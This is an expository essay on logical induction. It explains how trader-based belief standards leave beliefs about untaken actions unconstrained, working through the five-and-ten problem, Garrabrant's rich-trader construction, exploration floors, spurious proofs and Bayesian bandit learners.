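# Why trader-based standards of belief do not constrain beliefs about actions never taken

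## Beliefs as market prices, and an agent that chooses by them

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical and logical statements, including those about what a given computer program will output. It treats the probabilities as market prices at which programs can trade. The reasoner's beliefs count as good if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) states this standard precisely and gives an algorithm that meets it.

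The theory covers statements about programs, so if an agent is a program, the theory also covers statements about what it will do. Such an agent can look up the market's forecast for each of its options and choose the option with the best one. But bets on the outcome of an option it does not choose are refunded, so traders earn nothing by correcting a false forecast about that option. An agent can therefore fully meet the standard and still never choose its best option.

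### Why classical coherence asks too much

Classical probability theory deals well with uncertainty about the world. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An onlooker who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see. Thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell, so the onlooker has to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives the new probabilities. But the onlooker may also be unsure because they have not done a calculation. For example, if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, the onlooker already has all the information needed to work out the output.

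Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. It requires that if A implies B, then A cannot be more probable than B. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. In standard logic a true sentence follows from any sentence, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and a reasoner who obeys the rule must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the probability of φ must be 0. A coherent reasoner therefore already knows every digit of π. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, and by 1950 I. J. Good had noticed the trouble it causes.

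The best-known defence of coherence is an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities, that together lose money however things turn out. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and no rain a probability of 0.4 will sell a ticket on each for 0.4, where the winning ticket pays 1. They collect 0.8 and must pay out 1 whether or not it rains. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to support the laws of probability. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that requiring a reasoner to be safe from every Dutch book is implausibly strong. A bookie can make one from a single logical fact that the reasoner has not worked out, such as a digit of π, so a reasoner who is safe from every bookie has to know all of logic. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him, called for a weaker standard. Logical induction provides one by limiting the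 bookies' computing power and by allowing the reasoner to lose to them as long as the losses stay finite.

### Shares, traders and exploitation

Every sentence φ of a formal language has a share, worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. On each day *n*, the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner considers φ 75 per cent likely. A market, in this theory, is the sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, which a computer program must be able to produce.

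The deductive process, a growing list of sentences established as true, determines which shares turn out to be worth 1. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The list grows slowly, like a database where mathematicians file machine-checked proofs, and the reasoner's task is to price sentences well long before their proofs are added.

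A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a rule that turns the prices through that day into an order, such as 3φ − 2ψ, which means buying three shares of φ and selling two of ψ. If φ costs 0.40 and ψ costs 0.30, the order costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, and the full record of the trade is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every trade is worth exactly zero at that day's prices, so a trader gains only if the shares later turn out to be worth more than it paid.

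Traders work under two restrictions. First, their strategies must be "efficiently computable", meaning that the time needed to compute them grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues do not consider polynomial time essential; a tighter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner. Second, the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes a trader jump from buying to selling.

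Continuity in traders' orders protects the market from paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose a sentence χ says "the price of χ today is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise χ is false and sellers profit. If a trader buys below 0.5 and sells from 0.5 upwards, no price will balance its orders. But if its orders change continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is some price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there. An agent that consults a market about its own decision creates the same kind of loop, so continuity matters there too.

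Many of a trader's shares concern sentences that the deductive process has not yet reached, so their value is not yet known. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore compute a trader's worth in every world still consistent with Dₙ. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not". It may violate deeper facts of mathematics, since a limited reasoner cannot check those. On any day, a trader therefore has a range of possible net worths, one for each remaining world.

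A trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days and all worlds remaining on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it gains without limit while risking only a bounded loss. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process establishes the sentence on day *t*. Before day *t*, the sentence is false in some remaining worlds. In those worlds the trader has lost 0.5 per day, so its loss never exceeds 0.5*t*. From day *t* onwards, the sentence is true in every remaining world, so each share is worth 1 and the trader is ahead by 0.5*n* on day *n*.

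A trader can profit even from sentences that the deductive process never decides. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof, but neither φ nor ψ does. Ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten shares of ψ at 0.30 together cost 5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the bundle is worth at least 10. The definition depends only on the value of the holdings in the remaining worlds, not on whether a particular share ever pays out.

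A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Very roughly, their algorithm merges the traders into one large trader, admits more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and they offer it only as a theoretical account of good reasoning.

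The criterion rules out only unlimited profit, so it tolerates a good deal of error. For example, a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were set to zero, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many good properties from this one condition. In most of their arguments, they suppose that the market has some lasting defect, describe a trader that would repeatedly profit from it, and conclude that the defect cannot last.

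Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of φ fell below *p* − ε infinitely often and also rose above *p* + ε infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 2ε from each swing. (This trader's orders jump, so the full proof uses a smoothed version.) So the price of every sentence converges to a limit. The limits are also coherent, with theorems at 1, refutable sentences at 0, and the rest obeying the laws of probability. A logical inductor approaches classical coherence over time without reaching it on any particular day.

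A second guarantee, provability induction, is that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* tends to 1. If the price fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the theorem to be proved and gain at least ε. By the same reasoning, the prices of an efficiently written sequence of refutable sentences tend to 0. For example, suppose a program, prg, takes enormously long to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each particular *n*, running the program proves the sentence "prg(*n*) is 0, 1 or 2", but the run may finish long after day *n*. Because the sentences are quick to write down, their prices on day *n* still tend to 1, well ahead of the proofs. Where no efficient method can find a pattern, prices tend to match frequencies. If no efficient method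 predicts the late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.1.

In each of these arguments, a trader profits by removing the error. The arguments therefore don't rule out errors that no trader can profit from removing, and conditional beliefs can contain such errors.

### Conditional beliefs and conditional contracts

To compare options, a reasoner needs beliefs about what follows if it takes each of them. The usual way to extract these from probabilities is the ratio formula:

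P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ)

When the formula uses market prices, the denominator may be 0. The numerator may also be larger than the denominator, because early market prices may not yet reflect how "and" works. If "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ has a price of 0.01, the formula gives 1,200 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues handle both cases by using the ratio only when the numerator is smaller than the denominator, and otherwise setting the conditional probability to 1. So if a condition has a price of 0, every sentence is certain given that condition, including both φ and its negation. They call this convention nonstandard but convenient. They suggest the principle of explosion, the rule that anything follows from a contradiction, as a justification, and add that readers may ignore the case.

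When ψ is compatible with the axioms, the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the theory that has ψ as an extra axiom. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, links this result to the fact that a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. One can therefore condition on such a sentence without trouble, whereas conditioning beliefs that have reached 0 or 1 in the limit "can cause problems".

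If the axioms refute ψ, the result about conditioning is vacuous. Once ψ is added to the deductive process, from some day on, no consistent world remains in which to value a trader's holdings. No trader can then exploit the market, so any prices satisfy the criterion. The 2016 paper gives no guarantee that a logical inductor's beliefs conditional on a refuted sentence are reasonable, and lists this as an open question.

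Choosing also takes expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the theory averages the prices of a series of threshold sentences:

E(X) = (1/*k*) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/*k*") + … + P("X > (*k* − 1)/*k*")]

On day *n* the number of thresholds, *k*, is *n*, so the estimate becomes finer over time. Suppose X is certain to be either 0.5 or 1, and the market gives probability *q* to its being 1. With ten thresholds, the first five sentences cost 1 and the last five cost *q*, so E(X) = 0.5 + 0.5*q*, the ordinary average. This definition is roundabout, but it keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 even while the prices behind it are incoherent. Replacing the prices with conditional prices gives the conditional expectation E(X | ψ).

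No share in the market pays out on "φ given ψ", but a trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. The result is a conditional contract: a combination of shares that pays only if a stated condition holds and nets to zero otherwise. Let *p* be the market's value for P(φ | ψ). The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells *p* shares of ψ. The cost is P(φ and ψ) − *p* × P(ψ), which is zero by the definition of *p*. If ψ costs 0.20 and "φ and ψ" costs 0.05, then *p* is 0.25, and the contract has these payoffs:

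| What turns out to be true | One share of "φ and ψ", bought | 0.25 shares of ψ, sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ and φ | +1 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| ψ without φ | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| not ψ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the terms of a fair bet on φ at 25 per cent. In the third row, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even, whether or not φ is true and however wrong the 25 per cent figure may have been. A trader that expects φ to be less than 25 per cent likely given ψ places the opposite order, and its third row is also zero.

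The ratio *p* becomes unstable when ψ is very cheap, which would conflict with the continuity rule. A trader can avoid the division by scaling down the whole order, buying P(ψ) shares of "φ and ψ" and selling P(φ and ψ) shares of ψ. This also costs nothing and varies continuously with the prices, though the stake shrinks as P(ψ) falls. To bet on a conditional expectation, the trader similarly buys 1/*k* of a share in each sentence of the form "X > *i*/*k* and ψ" and sells E(X | ψ) shares of ψ. If ψ holds, the trader receives the difference between X and the market's forecast of it, to within 1/*k*. If ψ fails, the trader receives and owes nothing.

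Bets of this kind are much older than logical induction. Baratgin's *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* describes how de Finetti explained the statement "if E₂, then E₁" by comparing it to a bet. The bettor wins if both events occur and loses if E₂ occurs without E₁. If E₂ does not occur, the bet is called off. In that last case, de Finetti gave the conditional statement a third value, neither true nor false, and he used this idea as a step towards defining conditional probability as a reasoner's coherent judgement. The classic text is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). In most bets, the bettors have no influence over whether the condition is met. For example, a bet on a horse may be called off if the horse is lame on the day, but the bettors' opinions of its speed don't affect whether it is lame. When the condition is an agent's own action and the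 agent reads the odds before acting, the odds can affect whether the condition is met.

### The agent and the five-and-ten problem

The simplest agent of this kind comes from a short essay by the first author of the 2016 paper. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that outputs either 5 or 10 each day. Write Aₙ for its output on day *n*. Its utility is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so the 5 brings 0.5 and the 10 brings 1. The agent computes two conditional expectations from the day's prices and applies this rule:

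choose 5 if E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10); otherwise choose 10

The agent breaks ties by taking the 10. It follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory, which ranks each act by the utility expected given that one performs it. The agent is a short program that refers to the market, and the market prices sentences about the agent, such as "A₇ = 10", along with all the others. Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process works out the agent's day-*n* choice and its utility by day *n* + 1, so that bets made on day *n* have a definite value by then.

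The choice is an old puzzle called the five-and-ten problem. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about the money. People find this choice trivial, but it becomes hard for an agent that reasons about itself as part of the world. If such an agent knows that it will take the ten, then the probability that it takes the five is 0, and the ratio formula gives 0/0 for anything conditional on taking the five. The entry *5-and-10* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work appeared, gives a version in everyday language, in which the agent supposes that it takes the 5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, infers that 5 must be more than 10, and so takes the 5.

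Garrabrant's version repeats the puzzle every day, so the agent has many chances to learn. A good agent should satisfy lim Aₙ = 10. Since the only possible outputs are 5 and 10, this means that from some day on it always takes the 10. This is a weak requirement, because the better option is the same each day, a wrong choice does no lasting damage, and nobody is trying to predict or outwit the agent.

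For each *n*, "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" is a theorem that a program can write down quickly. Its negation, "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ is less than 1", is refutable, so by provability induction its price tends to 0. Dividing that price by the price of "Aₙ = 10" gives the conditional probability that Uₙ is less than 1. On days when the price of "Aₙ = 10" is above some fixed level, say 0.01, this probability also tends to 0, so E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) must be close to 1 late enough in the sequence. In the same way, E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) must be close to 0.5 on days when the price of "Aₙ = 5" is above the fixed level. When both prices are above that level, the agent takes the 10.

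That cannot continue if, from some day on, the agent always makes the same choice. The sentences reporting that choice are then a sequence of theorems that is easy to generate, so their prices tend to 1 and the prices of sentences reporting the other choice tend to 0. For the option the agent has given up, the ratio formula divides one price tending to 0 by another, and provability induction no longer determines the result. If the agent always takes the 10, it loses nothing, but a logical inductor can also keep it taking the 5 forever.

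## How a logical inductor can keep an agent on the worse option

Garrabrant builds such a market by giving one trader most of the money at the start. This trader bets that taking the 5 will bring 0.5, which is correct, and that taking the 10 will bring almost nothing, which is false. The agent reads the resulting prices and takes the 5. All bets about taking the 10 then cancel out, so the rich trader loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day.

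### A market with one rich trader

The construction starts from the algorithm in Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper, which merges all efficiently computable traders into one. The algorithm numbers the traders and includes copies of each with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy with budget *b* must scale down any order that could leave it more than *b* in debt in some world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. The algorithm then multiplies the orders of trader *k*'s copy with budget *b* by 2^(−*k*−*b*), so later traders and larger budgets count for less, and all the copies together can never lose more than 2. On each day *n*, it searches for prices at which the merged trader gains at most 2^(−*n*) in any world, so the trader's total gains always stay below 1.

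Garrabrant's version adds a trader with a far larger budget than the others, say 98 against their combined 2. A simplified calculation shows how strongly this trader can influence *v*, the forecast for the 10. If the agent takes the 10, the buyer of a conditional contract receives the utility minus *v*, so a buyer can lose at most *v* and a seller at most 1 − *v*. If both sides stake their whole budgets, the rich trader can sell 98/(1 − *v*) contracts and the others can buy 2/*v*. These numbers are equal at *v* = 0.02, when each side trades 100 contracts, so the forecast equals the other traders' share of the money. The rich trader can use the same 98 to support the forecast for the 5, because the agent takes only one of the two options and only one set of bets can lose.

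Each day then goes as follows:

1. The prices settle with E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) near 0.5 and E(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) near 0.02.
2. The agent compares the two numbers and takes the 5.
3. By day *n* + 1, the deductive process has listed the agent's choice and its utility of 0.5.
4. Contracts on the 5 pay almost nothing to either side, because the forecast was right. Contracts on the 10 net to zero.
5. The rich trader still has its 98 and the others still have about 2, so the next day's prices come out the same.

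The agent takes the 5 as long as *v* is below 0.5. In the simplified calculation, this holds whenever the pessimist has more than half of the money. The share required depends on the payoffs. To keep an agent on an option worth 0.01 when another is worth 1, the pessimist would need more than 99 per cent of the money.

This works only if the price of "the agent takes the 10" stays above 0. If the price were exactly 0, the convention for conditional probabilities would set the forecast for the 10 to 1, and the agent would take the 10.

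Garrabrant assumes that each day's result arrives by the next day, which keeps the rich trader's money from being tied up. Until the deductive process rules out that the agent took the 10 on day *n*, the trader might still owe its whole budget on that day's contracts, and the budget rule would stop it from making the same bets again. When results take longer, Garrabrant uses the trick only on some days. For example, if the result of day *n* arrives on day 2*n*, the trader can bet on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent then takes the 5 on infinitely many days, which is weaker than taking it every day but still prevents the agent from settling on the 10.

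### Why no trader exploits this market

The algorithm still provably produces a logical inductor when the rich trader is included. If an efficiently computable trader could exploit the market, its losses would be bounded, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does. That copy's gains would grow without limit. The other traders, including the rich one, can lose at most 100 in total, so the merged trader's gains would also grow without limit. But the algorithm keeps the merged trader's gains below 1, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

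The rich trader raises the limit on what others might win. For a copy with weight 1/1,024, the limit is about 1,024 × (1 + 100), or 103,424. This limit stays finite however large the starting fortune is, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

The gains and losses of a trader that knows the truth show why it cannot correct the forecast. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the 10" costs 0.01, and the forecast of the agent's utility if it takes the 10 is 0.05, when it should be 1. A share that pays the agent's utility if it takes the 10, and nothing otherwise, costs 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. As in the previous section, a trader can assemble this share from threshold sentences. The trader buys 100 of these shares for 0.05 and sells 5 shares of "the agent takes the 10", also for 0.05, so its order costs nothing.

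| What happens | 100 utility shares, bought | 5 shares of "takes the 10", sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 1 | +100 | −5 | +95 |
| The agent takes the 10 and gets 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| The agent takes the 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the 10 always brings 1, so the corrector would gain 95 if the agent ever took it. But the agent takes the 5 each day, so after a million days the corrector has still gained 0, even though the forecast was wrong by 0.95 every day.

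The definition of exploitation also counts unrealized gains in worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. On day *n* the agent's choice is still open, so the corrector's net worth is 95 in some worlds and −5 in others. By day *n* + 1 the choice is known and the contract is worth 0 in every remaining world. If the corrector repeats the order every day, its net worth stays between −5 and 95, which is not exploitation.

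Increasing the size of the order does not help either. If the corrector multiplies its order by *n* on day *n*, its possible gain grows to 95*n*, but its possible loss grows to 5*n*. Its possible losses then have no limit, so it cannot count as exploiting the market, which requires limited losses.

A corrector could still profit if it had enough money to push the forecast for the 10 up to 0.5. The agent would then take the 10, the corrector would win its bet, and the rich trader would have to pay. The construction prevents this by starting the corrector with too little money. The division of money never changes, because the bets that would change it never take effect.

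### Low estimates last and high estimates do not

Errors about the option the agent takes are much easier to correct. Suppose the forecast for the 5 is 0.9 and the agent takes it. A trader can sell 100 shares that pay the utility if the agent takes the 5, and buy 90 shares of "the agent takes the 5". This order also costs nothing. When the agent takes the 5, the trader owes 50 and receives 90, a gain of 40. The trader can repeat this every day, so a logical inductor has to lower the forecast towards 0.5.

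What the agent does next depends on the other forecast:

| Forecast for the 5 (true value 0.5) | Forecast for the 10 (true value 1) | Agent's choice | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | the 5 | Nothing changes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | the 5 | The forecast for the 5 falls to 0.5, and the agent stays with it |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | the 5 | The forecast for the 5 falls below 0.7, the agent switches to the 10, and its forecast rises to 1 |
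| 0.2 | 0.3 | the 10 | The forecast for the 10 rises to 1, and the agent stays with it |

An agent that overestimates an option is more likely to take it, which produces the evidence that corrects the estimate. An underestimate is self-confirming because it makes the agent avoid the option, so the evidence that would correct it never appears.

Once the agent has settled on an option worth *x*, the forecast for that option must be close to *x*, and the forecast for every other option must be no higher than *x*, or the agent would switch. The other forecasts need not be correct. If an untaken action is worth less than *x*, a wrong forecast does no harm, as in the last row of the table, where the forecast for the 5 can stay at 0.2 forever. The agent loses only when an option is worth more than *x* and its forecast is below *x*.

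Within that limit, the false forecast can be almost anything. In the five-and-ten problem, it could be 0.02 or 0.49, and it could change from day to day without any evidence to justify the change. If the agent has a thousand other options, the market can undervalue all of them at once.

The definition of exploitation does impose some limits, because it counts gains that are still only possible. For example, the forecast for the 10 cannot tend to 0 while its result is still open. At a forecast of 0.05, a corrector willing to risk 5 can buy 100 contracts and might gain 95. At a forecast of 0.0005, it can buy 10,000 contracts for the same risk and might gain 9,995. If the forecast kept falling towards 0, these possible gains would grow without limit while the risk stayed at 5, and the corrector would exploit the market. The rich trader can therefore hold the forecast at a low positive level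 but cannot push it to 0.

### Why the standard theorems do not correct the belief

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many results about the accuracy of logical inductors, but the several that seem to rule out a false forecast for the 10 do not apply here, because each has a condition that this case does not meet.

Logical inductors learn linear relations between sentences, provided that an efficient program can generate the relations. For example, "the agent takes the 10 and gets 1" is exactly as probable as "the agent takes the 10", so the theorem requires the difference between their prices to tend to 0. Suppose that on day *n* the first price is 0.02/*n* and the second is 1/*n*. The difference, 0.98/*n*, tends to 0, but the ratio, which the agent uses, is 0.02 every day. The theorem doesn't constrain this ratio, because it would have to cover the difference multiplied by *n*, and it covers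 only combinations with bounded coefficients.

Another theorem, called non-dogmatism, shows that the limiting price of a sentence is above 0 if the axioms do not refute the sentence. To prove this, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that starts with one dollar. It spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares with its dollar, and each could still be worth a dollar because the sentence might be true.

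This strategy requires a single sentence that stays undecided forever. "The agent takes the 10 on day *n*" is a new sentence each day, and the deductive process refutes it by the next day, so the trader's cheap shares become worthless before it can buy more. A price tending to 0 is also correct here, since the agent does not take the 10.

The theorem on conditioning looks more relevant because it concerns conditional prices. But its proof requires the price of the condition to stay above a fixed positive number on all but finitely many days, and the theorem places no constraint on conditional prices when the axioms refute the condition. If the agent takes the 5 on day *n*, the axioms refute "Aₙ = 10".

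In another version of the theorem, the prices on day *n* are conditional on the first *n* sentences of a list. Here, the condition would be that the agent has taken the 10 on every day so far. That condition is false from the first day the agent takes the 5.

Even a consistent condition would not be enough by itself. The theorem concerns prices under one condition over many days, but the agent uses a different condition each day. It uses the prices conditional on "A₇ = 10" only on day 7, and the criterion does not limit how wrong a market can be on a single day.

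The result that comes closest to what the agent needs is called unbiasedness from feedback. It gives each day a weight between 0 and 1, which an efficient rule computes from the market prices. If the weights add up to infinity, and an efficient program can find out each outcome before the next prediction that carries weight, the weighted average error of the predictions tends to 0. This works well for the 5, because each day can have a weight of 1 and the outcome is known by the next day. The forecast therefore cannot stay biased.

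For the 10, the natural choice is to weight only the days when the agent takes it. If the agent takes it on three days and never again, the weights add up to 3, and the theorem does not apply. One could instead give every day a weight of 1 and look at the full conditional contract, which pays the utility minus the forecast if the agent takes the 10 and pays 0 otherwise. On every day that the agent takes the 5, the contract's price and true value are both 0, so the market has no error by this measure, however wrong its forecast for the 10 is.

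Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the underlying difficulty as a problem about contradictory suppositions. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of elliptic curves with certain unusual properties. Once the theorem was proved, anything followed from that supposition. They see some reason to hope that a logical inductor would give sensible answers before a proof arrives, because its prices must still allow for both possibilities, but they don't guarantee it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem always consults the market during such a period, since its choice is still open, and Garrabrant's example of the rich trader shows that the answers can be badly wrong even then.

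### Keeping the probability of each action above a floor

In the comments under Garrabrant's essay, a reader, William_S, asked whether the rich trader was representative of the difficulty or whether the agent could fail in other ways. If it was representative, William_S suggested, one could add new traders whenever the agent faced a decision, with enough money to keep the market's probability of each action at or above some ε. Only the market's probabilities would have to meet this minimum, not the agent's actual chance of taking each action. William_S hoped that this would make the rich trader lose its money.

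Sam Eisenstat, another commenter, replied that the proposal would not have this effect. The rich trader's bets are void if the agent doesn't take the 10, so the trader loses nothing, whatever probability the market gave that choice. The trader can lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

The corrector's account confirms this. Suppose a floor raises the price of "the agent takes the 10" from 0.01 to 0.1, while the forecast for the 10 stays at 0.05. The 100 utility shares now cost 0.5, and the 5 shares that the corrector sells bring in 0.5. The order still costs nothing because both amounts are proportional to the price of the condition, and it still pays 95 if the agent takes the 10 and 0 if it takes the 5.

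A floor would also stop the market from being a logical inductor. If the agent takes the 5 every day, a trader can sell one share of "the agent takes the 10" each day at 0.1 and keep the money, because the share is worthless by the next day. The trader never has more than one share outstanding, so its risk is limited, and after 1,000 days it has gained 100. The new traders would need an endless supply of money to pay for this, and the rich trader could be one of the sellers.

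This also explains why the argument from provability induction in the previous section still fails when there is a floor. That argument needed the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than 1" to be negligible beside the price of "the agent takes the 10". In a market with a floor, "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than 1" and "the agent takes the 10 and gets 1" are both false every day. A trader profits equally from selling either one, yet their prices have to add up to about 0.1. Past results give no reason to prefer any particular split of that 0.1. The agent has to take the 10 to produce evidence about it, and the purpose of exploration is to make the agent do so.

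### When a proof gives the answer

Eisenstat also pointed out that two changes to the market would solve the five-and-ten problem itself. The prices must obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on each day, and every statement that already has a proof must have a price of 1.

The statement "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" has a short proof, so its price would soon be 1. The price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets 1" would then exactly equal the price of "the agent takes the 10". Even if both prices were one in a billion, their ratio would be 1. The forecast for the 10 would be correct, and the agent would take it.

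Paper gains already push an ordinary logical inductor in the same direction. Suppose that by day *n* the deductive process has established that taking the 10 would bring 1, but not which option the agent takes. The worlds in which the agent takes the 10 and gets 0, where the corrector would lose 5, are then no longer open. If the corrector multiplies its order by *n*, its net worth on day *n* is 95*n* in some open worlds and at least 0 in all of them. This counts as exploitation, even though the gain disappears the next day and the corrector never collects anything.

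Besides the timing condition, Garrabrant's construction therefore requires that if the agent's choice is still open on day *n*, the deductive process has not yet settled what taking the 10 would yield. A slow deductive process can meet this condition even in the five-and-ten problem, because it must list every theorem eventually but not by any particular day. If the process lists short proofs promptly, the rich trader cannot maintain its false forecast in this example.

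Eisenstat considered the example mainly an illustration. The research aimed at decisions where the agent cannot prove what each action would lead to, at least with its available computing power, and must generalise from experience instead. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the basic sentences in a logical inductor need not be about mathematics and could describe the bits of a webcam image. Suppose an agent's utility depends on what a camera records after it acts. No axiom connects the action to the recording, so no proof can establish what the camera would have shown after a different action. The market can learn the connection only from days on which the agent took that action. If there are few such days or none, worlds in which the action turns out badly remain possible, and a pessimistic trader can keep the forecast for that action low.

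### Spurious proofs

Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities can fall into a similar trap. Such an agent searches for proofs of statements like "if I take this action, my utility will be *u*" and chooses the action with the highest proven utility. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". So if the agent takes the 5, the statements "if I take the 10, my utility will be 1" and "if I take the 10, my utility will be 0" are both true. A proof of such a misleading statement is called a spurious proof.

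A spurious proof can cause the choice that makes its conclusion true. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 0.5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of S before any other proof about its options and acts on it. It takes the 5 and gets 0.5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because the agent does not take the 10. Any proof of S would therefore make S true, and this is provable in the agent's own logic. Löb's theorem then implies that S has a proof. Nothing later contradicts S, just as nothing contradicts the market's false forecast. Garrabrant regards spurious proofs as another form of the same problem.

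One remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it will not take. If its logic is consistent, the agent then cannot prove in advance that it will avoid an action. Garrabrant describes the rule as the counterpart of exploration for agents that use proofs.

Some proof-based agents do not need the rule. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) describes an agent for which an untaken action may provably lead to several different outcomes at once. These spurious implications never leave the agent with a worse outcome than it could have had, because a false condition implies good outcomes as well as bad ones. If the agent could prove that it would not take the 10, it could also prove that taking the 10 leads to the best possible outcome. It would then act on a proof of the best outcome, and because the proof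 is valid, it would get that outcome.

This protection depends on the agent having access to every proof. An agent with an incomplete search might find the pessimistic implication and miss the optimistic one. A market has a similar weakness because it must give a single forecast for each option, and a rich enough trader can make that forecast pessimistic.

In a comment on Garrabrant's essay, cousin_it noted that the chicken rule is also unnecessary for agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will ever stop and whether any given statement has a proof. cousin_it took this to suggest that the trouble with untaken actions comes from approximating ideal reasoning, not from ideal reasoning itself. Eisenstat agreed that it would be interesting to carry over more ideas from agents that use proofs, but thought that learning from experience was probably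 a different kind of problem and would need new ideas.

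## The same trap in Bayesian learners and in games

More than forty years before logical induction, economists described learners that give up on their best option. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treated a seller who does not know how demand depends on price as a gambler at a slot machine with two arms, who can find out what an arm pays only by pulling it. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises the result that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices, and follows the best possible policy, may never learn the true demand. Economists call this incomplete learning.

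Rothschild's seller is a Bayesian learner. It starts with prior probabilities for the possible states of the world and updates them by Bayes' theorem after each observation. It also plans ahead, so it will give up some reward now if the information it gains is likely to be worth more later.

### The two-armed bandit

Suppose a safe arm pays 0.5 in every round. A second, risky arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the learner assigns probability *p* to the first case. One pull of the risky arm reveals which case is true. The learner has a discount factor *g*, meaning that it values a reward one round later at *g* times the same reward now. With *g* = 0.9, receiving 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − *g*) = 10, and always pulling the safe arm is worth 5.

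If the learner pulls the risky arm once and then keeps to whichever arm is better, its expected total is:

*p* × 1/(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*) × 0.5*g*/(1 − *g*)

The first term is the case where the risky arm pays 1 forever. The second is the case where the learner gets nothing in the first round and then returns to the safe arm. The total is greater than 0.5/(1 − *g*), the value of the safe arm, when

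*p* > (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. For a learner with *p* = 0.05, trying the risky arm is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4.5 = 4.775, which is less than 5, so it pulls the safe arm. Pulling the safe arm gives it no information about the risky one, so *p* stays at 0.05 and the learner never tries the risky arm. If the risky arm in fact pays 1, the learner gets half of what it could have had.

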